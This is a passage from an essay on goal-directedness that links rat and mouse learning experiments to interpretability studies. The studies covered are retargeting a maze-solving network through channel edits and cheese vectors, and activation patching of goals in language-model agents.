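The mouse wants the cheese in every row, and the experimenter varies only what its steps lead to, so this experiment resembles contingency degradation, not devaluation. A mouse that had become ill from cheese and now avoided it would also adapt to the ice and the cheese, but would choose the opposite direction in every row. An experimenter can therefore infer the mouse's goal from how it adapts, without changing that goal. But four stored responses, one for each row, would produce the same behaviour, and as with the delivery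 robot's list of paths, there would then be no single state that someone could set to redirect the mouse.

Kenton and colleagues also propose a test for whether an agent values something for its own sake. The experimenter makes the mouse equally likely to get cheese wherever it stands. If the mouse then no longer cares how slippery the ice is, it valued its position only as a means of getting cheese. A mouse that could act on a change in the cheese's likely location would still respond to it, because it wants the cheese.

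The mouse has to know about each change, and Kenton and colleagues suggest that it might learn this over repeated trials, with the experimenter recording its behaviour once it has settled. The extinction test, by contrast, rules out new learning. A rat with a strong habit might ignore an omission schedule for days and then give up pressing. It adapted if judged by its settled behaviour, but was acting out of habit if judged by the extinction test. Both verdicts are correct, because the first is about the rat's behaviour over weeks and the second is about its behaviour on one afternoon.

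The same distinction determines whether an artificial system counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues do not consider a thermostat an agent, because it will not adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room. They do count the thermostat *together with its designers* as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, they count the training process as an agent but not, in general, the finished policy, because nothing changes the policy after training. For example, a trained network may go left when it sees cheese on the left and right when it sees cheese on the right, but it would keep following that fixed rule if someone swapped the controls for left and right.

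This classification helps identify where a system's goal-directedness comes from, but it can't show whether a state inside a finished network works as a goal. Testing that requires changing the state itself.

### Redirecting a network that solves mazes

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, changed the goal of a 3.5-million-parameter network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes, and watched its behaviour. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner region. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes to the corner. Three distances measured in the maze predicted its choice in 82.4% of cases, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese", so the choice depends on the layout.

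About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers whose positions correspond roughly to places in the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels in which the high numbers appear where the cheese is. They first tested these channels by running the network on one maze while replacing the channels' activity with activity recorded in a different maze. If the channels matter because they register where the cheese is, substituting activity from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing.

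At the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide, transplants from mazes with the cheese somewhere else changed the network's most likely move in 40% of cases across 200 mazes. Transplants from mazes with the cheese in the same place changed it in 11%. The activity in the channels therefore meets M* for the move at that square. Because the control transplants sometimes changed the move too, the channels must also carry something besides the position of the cheese that affects behaviour. Two transplants that register the cheese at the same spot can have different effects, so "the channels register cheese at this spot" does not have a fully determinate effect.

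The researchers then edited the channels by hand. Setting one number out of 32,768 to a high value often made the network move to the corresponding place in the maze. To measure how well this worked, they targeted every square in turn, with the cheese removed, and calculated the average probability of each correct step along the direct route.

| What the researchers changed | Average probability of a correct step (13 × 13 mazes) |
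|---|---|
| one number in one channel | 0.647 |
| one number in each of the 11 channels | 0.695 |
| the position of the cheese itself | higher than either edit |

These figures are less impressive than they look. If each move had a 0.647 probability of being correct, the network would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move about 1% of the time, or about 3% with a probability of 0.695, although it could still arrive after a detour. The researchers had also tuned the size of the edits for the best results. The edits worked less often in larger mazes and for squares far from the usual route to the top right corner, so the effect is not very stable.

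Since moving the cheese worked better than any edit, Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has other, unidentified ways of tracking cheese. If so, the 11 channels are too narrow a description of what controls the network's destination. The position of the cheese is a better description, because moving the cheese changes all of the tracking mechanisms together.

It is also doubtful that these edits changed the network's goal. If a cheese-seeking network represents the cheese as being in the wrong place, it will go to the wrong place with its goal unchanged. Editing a channel that tracks cheese looks more like causing that kind of error than changing the goal. Mini and colleagues accurately call their edits retargeting, but they also describe the 11 channels as representing a goal. The goal cell and the map are different variables, and for a cheese-seeker the channels belong with the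 map.

Another of their experiments comes closer to changing the goal. They recorded the network's activity in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it, and used the difference as a "cheese vector" that they could add or subtract. Subtracting it made the network much less likely to head for the cheese at the dividing square in 100 mazes, and adding it made no difference. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner sent the network there more often, and subtracting it did nothing. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the corner vector at the same time produced both effects. That amounts to moving the network from one of its two destinations towards the other, as a change of goal should. But a variable with the values *cheese* and *corner* should be adjustable in both directions, and each vector works in only one. The researchers also report that subtracting the cheese vector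 often had the same effect as keeping the network from seeing the cheese, which again suggests a change in what it registers.

### Setting a goal inside a language model

Researchers have since tried similar transplants in language models, which produce text one word or word fragment (*token*) at a time and can act as agents when their output includes moves or commands. A language model processes its input through a series of layers, with a list of numbers for every token at each layer. In *activation patching*, an experimenter runs the model on one input but replaces some of these numbers with those from a run on another input. If the inputs differ only in the goal, and the patched model acts on the second input's goal, the replacement caused the change in behaviour.

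*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports all-or-nothing results from this test on GPT-OSS-20B, in a task where the model has to move an agent to a goal position. The experimenters changed either the goal position or the agent's position, and used only cases where the best move differed between the two versions and the model chose a best move in both. This rules out the possibility that the model simply plays badly.

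| What the experimenters replaced | Result |
|---|---|
| numbers at one layer | the model's move changed in 0 of 456 runs |
| numbers at all layers | the move always changed |
| control: replacement that should leave the best move the same | the move stayed the same in 144 of 144 runs |

The control shows that patching does not disrupt the model's choice when both versions call for the same move, but it does not test for side effects on the model's other behaviour.

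The failure of single-layer patches does not show that the goal has no effect, because the rest of the model still holds the original description of the task and later layers can read it from there. That description is a backup, like the bell in Sophie's case. Patching all layers overrides the backup but also replaces much besides the goal. The whole replaced state meets M* for the next move, but it is far from proportional, and citing it is about as informative as saying that a rat with a different brain would press a different lever. Moving the agent changes a belief about its present position and moving the goal changes the target, so an experiment that could tell these variables apart would need to replace less. The paper calls for further work to find the smallest effective changes.

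A representation that predicts behaviour well may also be hard to use for control. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) predicts how firmly a model has settled on one action from its representations at the last dozen or so tokens of reasoning before it has to act. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.771 with the actual values, where 1 would be perfect. Much of this came from simpler cues, since a baseline using only length reached 0.644 and one using only position reached 0.371.

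The researchers then tried to change the action by altering the same numbers. In one method they replaced parts of the representation with parts from another run in which the model preferred a different action. None of the methods could reliably control the action. The researchers note that this does not show that the representation is causally irrelevant, because they altered only particular layers and directions and had no direction already known to steer this model that they could use to check their methods. The result leaves M* undecided for this state, since prediction alone cannot settle it, as with the monkey recordings. The researchers were also reading how committed the model was to an action, which is not the same as a goal.

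Finer transplants may help to separate goals from beliefs. A language model contains many *attention heads*, components that collect information from earlier tokens. Each head compares a *query*, which determines what it looks for, with a *key* for every earlier token. It then gathers the *values* attached to the tokens whose keys match and writes the result into the model's running state. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) transplants these stages separately. Replacing a head's output changes what it writes, and the researchers use this to locate what they call goal heads. Replacing the query changes what the head looks for, and replacing the keys and values changes what it finds. The researchers use the transplants to steer the model towards a chosen sub-goal in a new context and to study when it selects the next one.

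This division is close to the one that devaluation and contingency degradation make in rats. If replacing the query sends the model after a different sub-goal while the keys and values stay the same, the experimenter has changed the model's goal but not its information about its surroundings. To show that the goal matters rather than one particular pattern of numbers, the experimenter could take replacement queries from several differently worded requests for the same sub-goal. If they all sent the model the same way, the wording would matter no more than the shade of the card does for Sophie. Transplanting a query from a reworded request for the *original* sub-goal should leave the model's behaviour unchanged, like the transplants from mazes with the cheese in the same place.
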